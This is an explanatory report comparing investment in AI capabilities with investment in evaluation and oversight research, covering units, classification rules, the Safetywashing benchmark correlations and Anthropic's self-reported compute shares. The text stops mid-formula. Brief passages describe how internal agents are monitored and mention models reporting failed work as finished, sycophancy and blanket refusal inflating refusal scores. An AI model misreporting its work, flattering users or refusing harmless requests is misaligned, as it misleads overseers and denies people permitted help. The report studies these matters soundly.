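# How investment in AI capabilities compares with investment in AI evaluation and oversight research

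## What is being compared, and why the estimates differ

Investment in AI capabilities is the money, working time and computing power that companies put into making AI systems able to do more. Investment in evaluation and oversight research goes into finding out how dangerous those systems are and developing ways for people to monitor and correct them. Capabilities receive far more investment, but published estimates of the gap differ by orders of magnitude, in good part because they use different units and divide by different totals.

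### Who spends what

Most leading-edge capability work happens in a few frontier laboratories, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Universities and governments do little of this work. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

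A laboratory's largest cost is compute, the processing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. The clearest accounts are those of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to publish them in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Other laboratories divide their compute differently. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between serving customers and research and development.

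Training the models that customers eventually see accounts for a minority of research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Safety researchers inside a laboratory also need chips for experiments, so the safety share of R&D compute reflects who gets to run them.

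In the companies with usable accounts, staff cost less than compute. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for its competitor Z.ai are $183 million and $72 million for the first half of that year. Not all staff do research. Anthropic employed about 5,300 people at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but that number includes salespeople and lawyers as well as engineers.

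Safety research has a wider range of funders than capabilities research. AI laboratories employ safety teams and give them compute. Philanthropic funders, such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), make grants to nonprofit groups and academics. Governments fund academic research and run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Universities contribute salaries, equipment and doctoral students' time. No single set of accounts covers all four, and a grant from a laboratory to a university can easily appear in the accounts of both.

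### The kinds of work

Capability work is research, engineering and computing meant to make AI systems able to do more. For example, an engineer is doing capability work when they retrain a model on a new mix of code to see whether it fixes more software bugs.

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. For example, a team might change how a model is trained so that it stops reporting failed work as finished. Two branches of safety research are especially relevant here. Evaluation research is about finding out what a model can do, how it behaves and how dangerous it is. Before a release, for instance, testers might give the model a series of hacking exercises on dummy computer networks and record how many it completes. Oversight research is about how people, or tools they trust, can monitor, check and correct AI systems.

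Oversight research includes finding ways to make AI monitoring systems miss less. Anthropic, for example, internally runs about 30,000 AI agents at a time, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. A monitor checks every action before it runs. A second system reviews the records afterwards and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

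All these definitions classify work by its purpose, which leaves room for dispute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, classify it by effect. They propose that laboratories publish how they divide their compute, and they would count any computation that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They don't adopt that rule, under which every laboratory's safety share would be zero.

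### Four units

Money is the obvious unit because it puts salaries and chips on one scale, but "investment" can mean several things. By the end of June 2026, investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic, and the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes from the filing. Treating capital raised as capability spending would therefore mostly count money that hadn't been spent. Capital expenditure, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, can be counted twice. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so the same chips can appear as a cloud company's capital expenditure and as a laboratory's rent.

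Investment can be measured by counting people, usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one. Olson (2026) measures the imbalance by headcount in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggesting that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Headcounts don't measure the resources each person has, so a researcher with a thousand chips counts the same as a researcher with a laptop.

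Investment can be measured in compute alone, either in chip-hours or as a percentage of a laboratory's total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track compute for the public, along with the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A laboratory could therefore give safety research a low share of its compute but a much higher share of its staff.

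Papers are the easiest unit to use because outsiders can count them, but they only measure what a laboratory chooses to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a marked fall in the safety share of Anthropic's published research, but acknowledged that the share of all its research, published or not, might not have changed. The company may have started publishing more of its capabilities research.

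### Share and ratio

People express the gap in two ways. The safety share is safety work as a percentage of a stated total, such as a laboratory's R&D compute. The capability-to-safety ratio is capability work divided by safety work in the same unit and period. If the total contains nothing except capability work and safety work, each converts into the other:

ratio = (100 − share) ÷ share

share = 100 ÷ (ratio + 1)

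Anthropic reported a share of 6% for its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The remaining 94% is capability work, which gives a ratio of 94 to 6, or about 16 to 1. The ratio would be 99 to 1 with a share of 1%, and about 7 to 1 with a share of 12%.

The "+ 1" in the second formula is easy to forget. Omitting it makes little difference at 16 to 1, where the share comes out as 6.3% instead of 5.9%, but at 1.5 to 1 it gives 67% instead of 40%. Rounding causes more trouble at high ratios. A share that rounds to 6% can be anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%, which corresponds to ratios from about 17 to 1 down to about 14 to 1.

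### One laboratory, eight answers

A hypothetical laboratory runs 100,000 chips all year, 75,000 for R&D and 25,000 for customers. It has 2,000 full-time employees, 1,000 of them in R&D. Each chip costs $20,000 a year, or about $2.30 an hour, which is within the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume. Each employee costs $500,000 a year. R&D therefore costs $1.5 billion for chips and $0.5 billion for staff, out of $3 billion for the whole laboratory.

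The safety teams have 120 people, who cost $60 million, and 3,000 chips, which cost another $60 million, so safety research costs $120 million in total. During the year, the laboratory's researchers finish 200 pieces of research, 20 on safety and 180 on capabilities. The company publishes papers on all 20 safety pieces but only 30 of the capability pieces, because it wants to keep the rest from its competitors.

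| Unit | Safety work | Narrow total | Share of narrow total | Capability-to-safety ratio within narrow total | Wide total | Share of wide total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 3,000 chips | 75,000 R&D chips | 4% | 24 to 1 | 100,000 chips | 3% |
| People | 120 FTE | 1,000 R&D staff | 12% | about 7 to 1 | 2,000 staff | 6% |
| Money | $120 million | $2 billion on R&D | 6% | about 16 to 1 | $3 billion in all | 4% |
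| Papers | 20 | 50 published | 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 200 published and unpublished | 10% |

Every figure in the table is correct, and they run from 3% to 40%. Safety's share of money falls between its share of compute and its share of people because the budget pays for both. Chips make up three quarters of the R&D budget here, so the share of money is closer to the share of compute (three quarters of 4% plus one quarter of 12% is 6%). If a laboratory spent more of its budget on chips, safety's share of the money would be lower even if its safety teams kept the same shares of staff and chips.

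Converting shares of the wide totals into ratios can also overstate the gap, because those totals include work that is neither safety nor capability research. Safety work uses 3% of all the laboratory's compute, which gives a ratio of 32 to 1 if the other 97% is counted as capability work. But that 97% includes 25,000 chips that serve customers. Without them, there are 72,000 capability chips and 3,000 safety chips, a ratio of 24 to 1.

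In Dean and Larsen's example of a public disclosure, which uses made-up numbers, the share also depends on what is counted and what it is compared with. Capabilities R&D takes 64% of a company's compute and non-capabilities R&D takes 4%, which is about 6% of R&D compute. (Non-capabilities R&D isn't quite the same as safety research, since it can include other work that does little for capabilities.) Adding the classifiers that screen customers' requests for misuse, which take another 4%, doubles the figure to 8% of all compute. Whether those classifiers count as safety research is a matter of definition.

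A total can cover much more than one company. Frontier laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so a total for the whole field includes many chips that never help train a frontier model. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The invented laboratory's $120 million safety budget is 0.04% of that total, compared with 6% of its own R&D budget. The 0.04% is a bad comparison because it sets one company's safety budget against a whole country's industry, but a careless estimate can make this mistake.

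### Three questions

Readers who see one of these figures will probably want to know how large the gap is, whether it matters and whether it is growing.

The size of the gap depends on the unit, the total and the definition of safety work used, and a ratio alone can't show whether the gap matters. Infobae reports Anthropic as saying that safety research often needs less compute than training very large models, so a 16 to 1 gap in compute could leave safety teams with all the chips they can use, or with too few. Determining which is true would require knowing what safety researchers would do with more compute, and whether the dangers they study are growing faster than their results.

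Suppose the invented laboratory doubles its safety budget next year, to $240 million, while its whole R&D budget triples to $6 billion. The safety share falls from 6% to 4%, the ratio of capability to safety spending rises from about 16 to 1 to 24 to 1, and the difference between them grows from $1.88 billion to $5.76 billion. The laboratory's managers could truthfully announce that they had doubled safety spending, while critics pointed out that its share had fallen by a third.

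## Deciding what counts as safety, evaluation or oversight work

A researcher could classify work by the team that does it, its topic or its measured effect instead of its purpose, and the choice of rule can change whether a project counts as safety or capability work. The researcher has to choose the rule before counting, because anyone who decides project by project with the total in view will be tempted to favour the figure they expected.

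### Four ways to sort

Classifying research by its purpose comes closest to how people ordinarily talk about AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a simple version, in which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. This includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as on catastrophes from future systems. This report's definition of safety research is narrower because it requires the harm to be serious, and two people applying it in good faith could disagree about which harms are serious.

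Work has a purpose before it has results, so this rule can classify next year's budget. But outsiders can't see purposes, and researchers have reasons to describe their own favourably. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that researchers may present capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, and that companies may do the same to look responsible. Researchers can also fool themselves. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* observes that most of the ways a project might help safety haven't happened yet, so people can reach any conclusion about whether the work does good.

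Sorting by team is the easiest option, because companies already have organisation charts and job titles. Its main weakness is what Ren and colleagues call "safety by association", where papers from safety teams or famous safety researchers get the label by default, even if they would look like ordinary capability papers with a new framing and different authors. Sorting by team also misses safety work done elsewhere, such as a product engineer's filter for requests about explosives. A reorganisation can also change the result. If the invented laboratory in the last section moved its 120 safety researchers into product teams, its safety share of R&D staff would fall from 12% to zero, although they would all still be doing the same jobs.

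Outsiders can sort every laboratory's published papers using the same list of topics, but the field doesn't agree on what the list should include. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm, which excludes defence against deliberate attacks. *AI Safety* (2024) notes that the US government's AI safety institute had working groups on "safety & security" and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The terms also change meaning. "Scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, but Ren and colleagues found researchers increasingly using it for methods that make models better at mathematics.

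The last option is to classify work by its measured effect on a model, whatever its stated purpose or label. Dean and Larsen propose a one-sided version that looks only at the effect on capability. Measured effects are harder to fake than stated purposes, but they are known only after the work is done, so the rule can't classify a budget in advance. It also can't classify an experiment that failed. And it handles evaluation research badly, because finding out that a model can plan a cyberattack doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

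### Hard cases

Training a model to follow instructions has a safety purpose, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to control. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. But people also prefer cleverer answers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that training on such preferences can amount to making a model more intelligent in general.

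*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written by someone who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020, defends that work but says that progress in RLHF is not automatically progress in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). One commenter on the post guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Anyone who accepted that guess would be unlikely to count RLHF as safety research. A workable compromise is to count specific projects, such as training a model to admit when it has failed, as safety research, and general instruction training as capabilities work.

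Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this transparency and treat it as a branch of safety research, though in principle it could also show engineers how to build a better model. Ren and colleagues left the area out of their measurements because it had no well-established benchmarks, so for now anyone counting safety research has little except a project's purpose by which to classify interpretability work.

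Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking exercises, are clearly evaluation research when a laboratory uses them to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, but they become capability work when engineers use them to train a better hacking tool. A test's original purpose doesn't determine how to classify it either. Researchers built GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, partly for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure general knowledge. Anyone counting this work therefore has to classify each use of a test, which requires records that outsiders rarely have.

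Information security includes stopping thieves from copying a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika list model theft among the risks of operating AI systems, but security falls outside the definition of safety in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* because a thief does harm on purpose. A more practical reason for caution is that most of the security budget would exist even if nobody worried about dangerous AI, since any company would protect an asset worth billions of dollars. There is a stronger case for counting research on protecting models in particular than for counting ordinary passwords and firewalls.

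Content moderation and the monitoring of deployed agents both mix research with running costs. Designing a filter that catches more requests for help with weapons is research, while applying it to every customer's request is a running cost that grows with sales. Similarly, if Anthropic doubled the roughly 30,000 agents it runs internally, it would need about twice as much computing power to check their actions, without learning anything new about oversight. Content moderation also raises the question of how serious a harm must be for preventing it to count as safety work, since a filter may block spam as well as recipes for nerve gas.

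Policy research has no direct effect on any model, so a strict effect rule would exclude it. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to require all work to reduce risk directly, because accidents also have indirect causes such as competitive pressure and weak regulation. On that view, studying how governments could check a laboratory's claims is safety work, but lobbying against such checks isn't, though the same department might do both. Including policy research barely changes the share of compute counted as safety work, but it can noticeably increase the number of people counted.

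Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, may be the largest single case that is hard to classify. The company has raised a reported $8 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), which cites *The Economist*. Its only planned product is an AI system that is both safe and far more intelligent than people. All $8 billion could count as safety funding if the company is classified by its name or stated purpose. But the company also says it will "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which fairly describes capability work.

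Singh reports that 29 new research companies of this kind raised $23 billion between them. If Safe Superintelligence is one of the 29, it accounts for about 35% of their funding, so how it is classified could change the group's safety share by 35 percentage points. Without a breakdown of its spending, it is better to list the company separately than to count it as either safety or capabilities.

### Judging work by the balance of safety and capability

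Hendrycks and Mazeika propose settling such disputes with measurements. They observe that a more intelligent model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if its goals are bad. A higher score on a safety test therefore doesn't show that a model has become safer overall, because the change that raised the score may also have made the model more capable.

They call such side effects "capabilities externalities". These are one kind of spillover between safety and capabilities work, which can run in either direction. Training a model on a large body of general data before it learns its particular task makes it more accurate and also better at coping with unusual inputs. Work on making a model more truthful can aim to make its answers right more often, match its confidence to how often it is right, or get it to report what it "believes". Hendrycks and Mazeika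 regard greater accuracy as plainly a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

Under their test, a researcher measures how much a method improves performance on a safety goal and how much it changes general capability, such as a model's accuracy at recognising ordinary images. The method counts as a safety advance if it improves safety more than greater capability usually does. More cautious researchers can require that capability barely change.

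One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary models with 75% accuracy detect 80% of anomalies and ordinary models with 85% accuracy detect 90%. A new method that raises detection from 80% to 90% while accuracy stays at 75% is a safety advance. A bigger model that reaches 90% detection and 85% accuracy does no better than ordinary models of the same accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika show with actual image models that detection tends to rise with accuracy, but that some methods improve detection without much gain in accuracy.

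Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the aim as a better "safety-capabilities ratio". Their ratio compares research results, for which nobody has a common unit, whereas the capability-to-safety ratio compares research inputs such as dollars or chips. Their test can help to decide which category a project belongs in, but it doesn't measure how much is invested in that category.

### How *Safetywashing* measures the overlap

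Two years later, Hendrycks, Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to safety benchmarks. They use the term "safetywashing" for passing off capability gains as safety gains. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a laboratory can report safety progress just by training a bigger model.

They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and the same spread, which stopped any test from dominating because of its units. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is that combination:

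capability score = weight 1 × rescaled score on benchmark 1 + … + weight 12 × rescaled score on benchmark 12

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Among the listed examples, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored lowest, at −7.56.

Next they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned every score so that higher meant safer, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Where there are no ties, the formula is:

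correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. If four models are in the same order on both lists, the correlation is 1. If two neighbours swap places, each differs by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. Opposite orders give −1. As a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the compute used to train each model, and mostly found the same pattern.

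The average correlation between capability benchmarks, about 0.68, served as the reference point for a high correlation. A "safety" benchmark that correlated with capabilities that strongly was hardly distinct from another capability test. Anything below 0.4 counted as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight experiments | 0.89 |
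| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions, used in oversight experiments | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
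| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, but a benchmark's topic was a poor guide to whether its scores did. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both belong to research on machine ethics, yet more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality and MACHIAVELLI tests how it tends to behave, although they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

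Even two measures of the same property can give different results. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a popular measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of the calibration error alone.

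When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a rising score is weak evidence of safety research, because scaling up a model would probably have raised it anyway. The correlation doesn't show that a particular project was really capability work, because it compares different models, whereas a project usually changes one. A team could improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable. The property being measured can also be important despite the correlation. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should give lower priority to properties that scale will improve.

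A low correlation doesn't indicate a benchmark's quality, as Ren and colleagues accept. A benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. WMDP's strong negative correlation follows almost directly from its design, since knowing more biology lowers the score. None of these figures measures investment, so "around half of safety benchmarks track capability" doesn't mean that half of safety spending is really capability spending.

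### Later tests of the method

The language models in *Safetywashing* include Llama 2 and the first Mixtral models, so its scores are out of date. Two studies from 2026 tried similar comparisons on newer models, and they support the general worry more than they support any particular figure.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked models similarly. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and dropped eight that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably. Several groups of safety benchmarks, including those on ethics, bias and privacy, were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to each other. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation with capability was negative. The results held up when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

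Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it turns down harmless ones. Scores on both were not closely correlated with capability. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so a laboratory could raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse nearly everything.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models similarly, and that format predicted agreement better than concept did. This complicates using correlations to judge what a test is about, because some of the overlap between safety and capability tests may come from shared formats such as multiple choice. The researchers add that a concept like bias may have several separate parts, in which case weak agreement between bias tests is not evidence that the tests are bad.

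Wang and colleagues found that whether a safety test for AI agents appears to measure safety or general capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, one such test, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when they averaged each model's success on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they used only the safe records. When they had tested only nine models, the correlation for safe records was 0.85, so someone classifying the test from that result would have concluded that this score mostly measured capability.

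They also found the reverse of safetywashing in AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore gets credit for safety. Correlations between capability and safety scores are a good reason to look more closely at a safety claim, but they vary too much with the scoring rule and the choice of models to be the only basis for classifying work.

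### When safety work needs capability

Many researchers object that useful safety work can't be separated from capability work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* argues that safety researchers should stay close to capability work, partly because new abilities create new problems. A model that accepts images needs tests that use images, and a model that reads long uploaded documents gives attackers new ways to attack it. Safety work also improves capabilities. A laboratory would want a model that stops inventing facts both because it is less dangerous and because it is a better product.

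Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require anyone to build stronger models, and that safety researchers can leave that work to the rest of the field and study the results. This is persuasive for work such as anomaly detection. It is less persuasive for evaluation research at a frontier laboratory, where the newest model may have dangers that tests of earlier models could not reveal. But testing a model that a company was going to build anyway is clearly safety research, while building a model in order to test it may not be.

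They also consider the claim that a laboratory with good motives should race ahead to build powerful AI first. They doubt that any laboratory could reliably keep such a lead, and they suggest that the extra resources might do more good in safety research. Whether or not the claim is right, counting racing ahead as safety work would mean counting a laboratory's entire training budget too, and the safety share would no longer separate safety spending from capabilities spending.

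The objection is stronger against the cautious version of their test, under which safety research should avoid any gain in capability. A researcher who followed that rule strictly would choose a project that made models slightly safer and no more capable over one that made them much safer and slightly more capable. That seems like a bad choice unless even small gains in capability are very dangerous.

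The count depends on how a laboratory assigns a mixed project's cost, whether or not the project is worth doing. A laboratory that publishes its own safety share, as Anthropic does, needs a rule for work that serves both safety and capabilities. It could assign each project to its main purpose, split the cost, or report mixed work separately. Reporting it separately gives readers the most information. If a laboratory reports 4% safety work, 10% mixed work and 86% capability work, readers can see that the safety share lies between 4% and 14%, depending on how they treat the mixed work.

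### One project list, three definitions

The hypothetical laboratory from the last section spends $3 billion a year, including $2 billion on R&D. Its safety teams spend $120 million. Three people receive the same list of projects and count the safety work.

The first counter uses a narrow definition, which covers only research that is mainly meant to prevent serious harm and doesn't make models measurably more capable. The second counts all research mainly meant to prevent serious harm, even if it makes models more capable. The third uses a broad definition, which covers any spending that helps to prevent harm, including running costs and work with other purposes.

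| Project | Cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | $30 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $25 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research on better monitors for agents | $25 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training models to admit failed work | $40 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions | $200 million | No | No | Yes |
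| Information security | $60 million | No | No | Yes |
| Filtering customers' requests | $80 million | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring customers' agents | $50 million | No | No | Yes |
| Policy research | $10 million | No | No | Yes |
| Everything else | $2,480 million | No | No | No |
| **Safety total** | | **$80 million** | **$120 million** | **$520 million** |
| **Share of all spending** | | **2.7%** | **4%** | **17.3%** |

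The narrow count excludes training models to admit failed work because the laboratory found that this training also made the models better at finishing tasks. The other three safety projects had no measurable effect on capability.

Only the first five projects belong to the $2 billion R&D budget. Safety, evaluation and oversight work makes up 4%, 6% or 16% of that budget, depending on which of the three definitions is used. If everything else in the budget counts as capability work, the ratios of capability spending to this work are 24 to 1, about 16 to 1 and about 5 to 1. Instruction training accounts for the whole rise from 6% to 16%, so when two estimates differ, the first thing to check is how each one classified it.

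The broad definition also makes it easy to include spending in the numerator that the denominator leaves out. Of the $520 million in safety spending, $200 million goes to security, filtering, monitoring and policy, which are outside the $2 billion R&D budget. The remaining $320 million is 16% of R&D, and the full $520 million is 17.3% of all spending. Dividing all $520 million by the R&D budget would wrongly give 26%.

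## Measuring the split inside a laboratory

A laboratory can apply a definition of safety work to itself much more precisely than an outsider can, because it has records of how its chips were used and can ask the people who used them. To calculate the share of its computing that goes to safety, it has to log its computing jobs, label their purpose, decide how to count jobs with more than one purpose, and choose a period to measure.

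### From jobs to a share

A job is a program, or group of programs, that holds a set of chips until it finishes or fails. The software that assigns chips to jobs can record how many chips each job held and for how long. Multiplying the two gives the job's size in chip-hours, so an experiment that runs on 500 chips for two days uses 24,000 chip-hours.

Adding up chip-hours only makes sense if the chips are alike, and often they aren't. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware. Suppose a laboratory's safety researchers have 10% of its chips, all of an older type that costs half as much as the others and runs at a quarter of their speed. Their share is then 10% of the chip-hours, about 5% of the cost and less than 3% of the calculations. Cost is the right unit for comparing their share with a budget, while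 calculations better indicate how much research they can do.

The log doesn't show why anybody ran a job. Researchers can quickly label a job when they submit it, but they may have reasons to prefer one label. A separate team could instead label jobs afterwards from project documents. It would be sensible to have researchers label their own jobs and somebody outside the research teams check a sample, including all of the largest jobs, because one wrong label on a huge job can matter more than hundreds on small ones.

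Outsiders have less information about the split. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A laboratory could use the same training program to teach a model to write better code or to admit that its code doesn't work.

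A compute log also leaves out people's time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track the capital share of their AI R&D spending, roughly the part that pays for computing instead of staff. In the invented laboratory from the earlier sections, R&D costs $1.5 billion for chips and $0.5 billion for staff, so its capital share is 75%. The safety teams spend $60 million on each, so their capital share is 50%. Measuring compute alone would therefore understate safety's share of total spending.

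### Shared jobs and unusual weeks

Suppose the same laboratory logs its 75,000 R&D chips for a week and finds that they divide like this:

| Use | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Training the next model | 30,000 |
| Other capability experiments | 34,500 |
| Safety research | 3,000 |
| Training that improves coding and honesty about equally | 3,000 |
| Idle, or running jobs that nobody labelled | 4,500 |

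The log is the same whichever rules the laboratory adopts, but the safety share isn't:

| Rule | Safety chips | Total | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the mixed training as capability work | 3,000 | 75,000 | 4% |
| Split the mixed training in half | 4,500 | 75,000 | 6% |
| Count the mixed training as safety work | 6,000 | 75,000 | 8% |
| Count it as capability work and leave out idle and unlabelled chips | 3,000 | 70,500 | 4.3% |
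| Count it as capability work and leave out the next model's training | 3,000 | 45,000 | 6.7% |

It seems right to count the next model's whole training run as capability work, because the laboratory would have trained the model even if it had no safety researchers. Safety researchers will study that model too, which is an argument for leaving the run out. The laboratory could therefore publish a second share that excludes the run, to show how it divides the remaining chips among experiments.

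How final training runs are counted may matter less over a whole year than in this example. Denain and Wu estimated that these runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Leaving out a tenth of the total would raise a 4% share only to 4.4%. In a single week, though, a laboratory may have no final run under way, or one that occupies a large part of its chips.

Safety work is uneven too, because much of the testing comes just before a release. Suppose the invented laboratory's safety teams use 2,500 chips in 48 weeks of the year and 9,000 in the other four, when they test new models. They average 3,000 chips, or 4%, but the share is 3.3% in an ordinary week and 12% in a testing week. The company could truthfully publish any of these figures, so it should choose the reporting period in advance, and a quarter or a year is much better than a week.

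### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic published figures for its own compute on 17 September 2026, along with measures of AI-led research and agent monitoring. Soni reported for Reuters that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week (13 to 20 July, according to Mint) went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, safety's share was about 12%.

Anthropic classified its compute as either safety work or capability work. It counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work, so it called its figures conservative. It also said that safety research often needs less compute than very large training runs.

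Other outlets describe the 12% differently. Ghaffary reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This makes 6% and 12% look like the ends of a range, and monitoring is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) presents the 12% as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work. Soni and Mint both give it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research.

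The two shares together put a limit on the size of AI-led research. If it used a quarter of R&D compute, its safety work accounted for 3 of the 6 percentage points (12% of 25%), and safety's share of the remaining compute was 4%. If it used 40%, the share elsewhere was only 2%. It can't have used much more than half, because 12% of half is already 6%, which would leave no safety work anywhere else. (Rounding stretches the limit to about 57%.)

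It is less clear why safety's share was higher in AI-led research. One possible reason is that AI-led research mostly excluded the largest training runs, which use a great many chips for capability work. If so, the difference would come from the size of those runs and wouldn't mean that Claude gives safety more attention than Anthropic's researchers do.

### What one self-reported week can show

The disclosure is good evidence of the share's rough size. Anthropic's labels would have to be very bad, or its definition of safety very narrow, for it to have misjudged a true share of 30% as 6%. The figure is much weaker evidence on finer questions, such as whether the usual share is 4% or 8%.

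Its precision depends first on the labels. According to Gan, Anthropic labelled the week's work on a best-effort basis. Mistakes don't cancel out in a case like this, because there is so much more capability work to mislabel. The relation is:

measured share = c × true share + f × (100% − true share)

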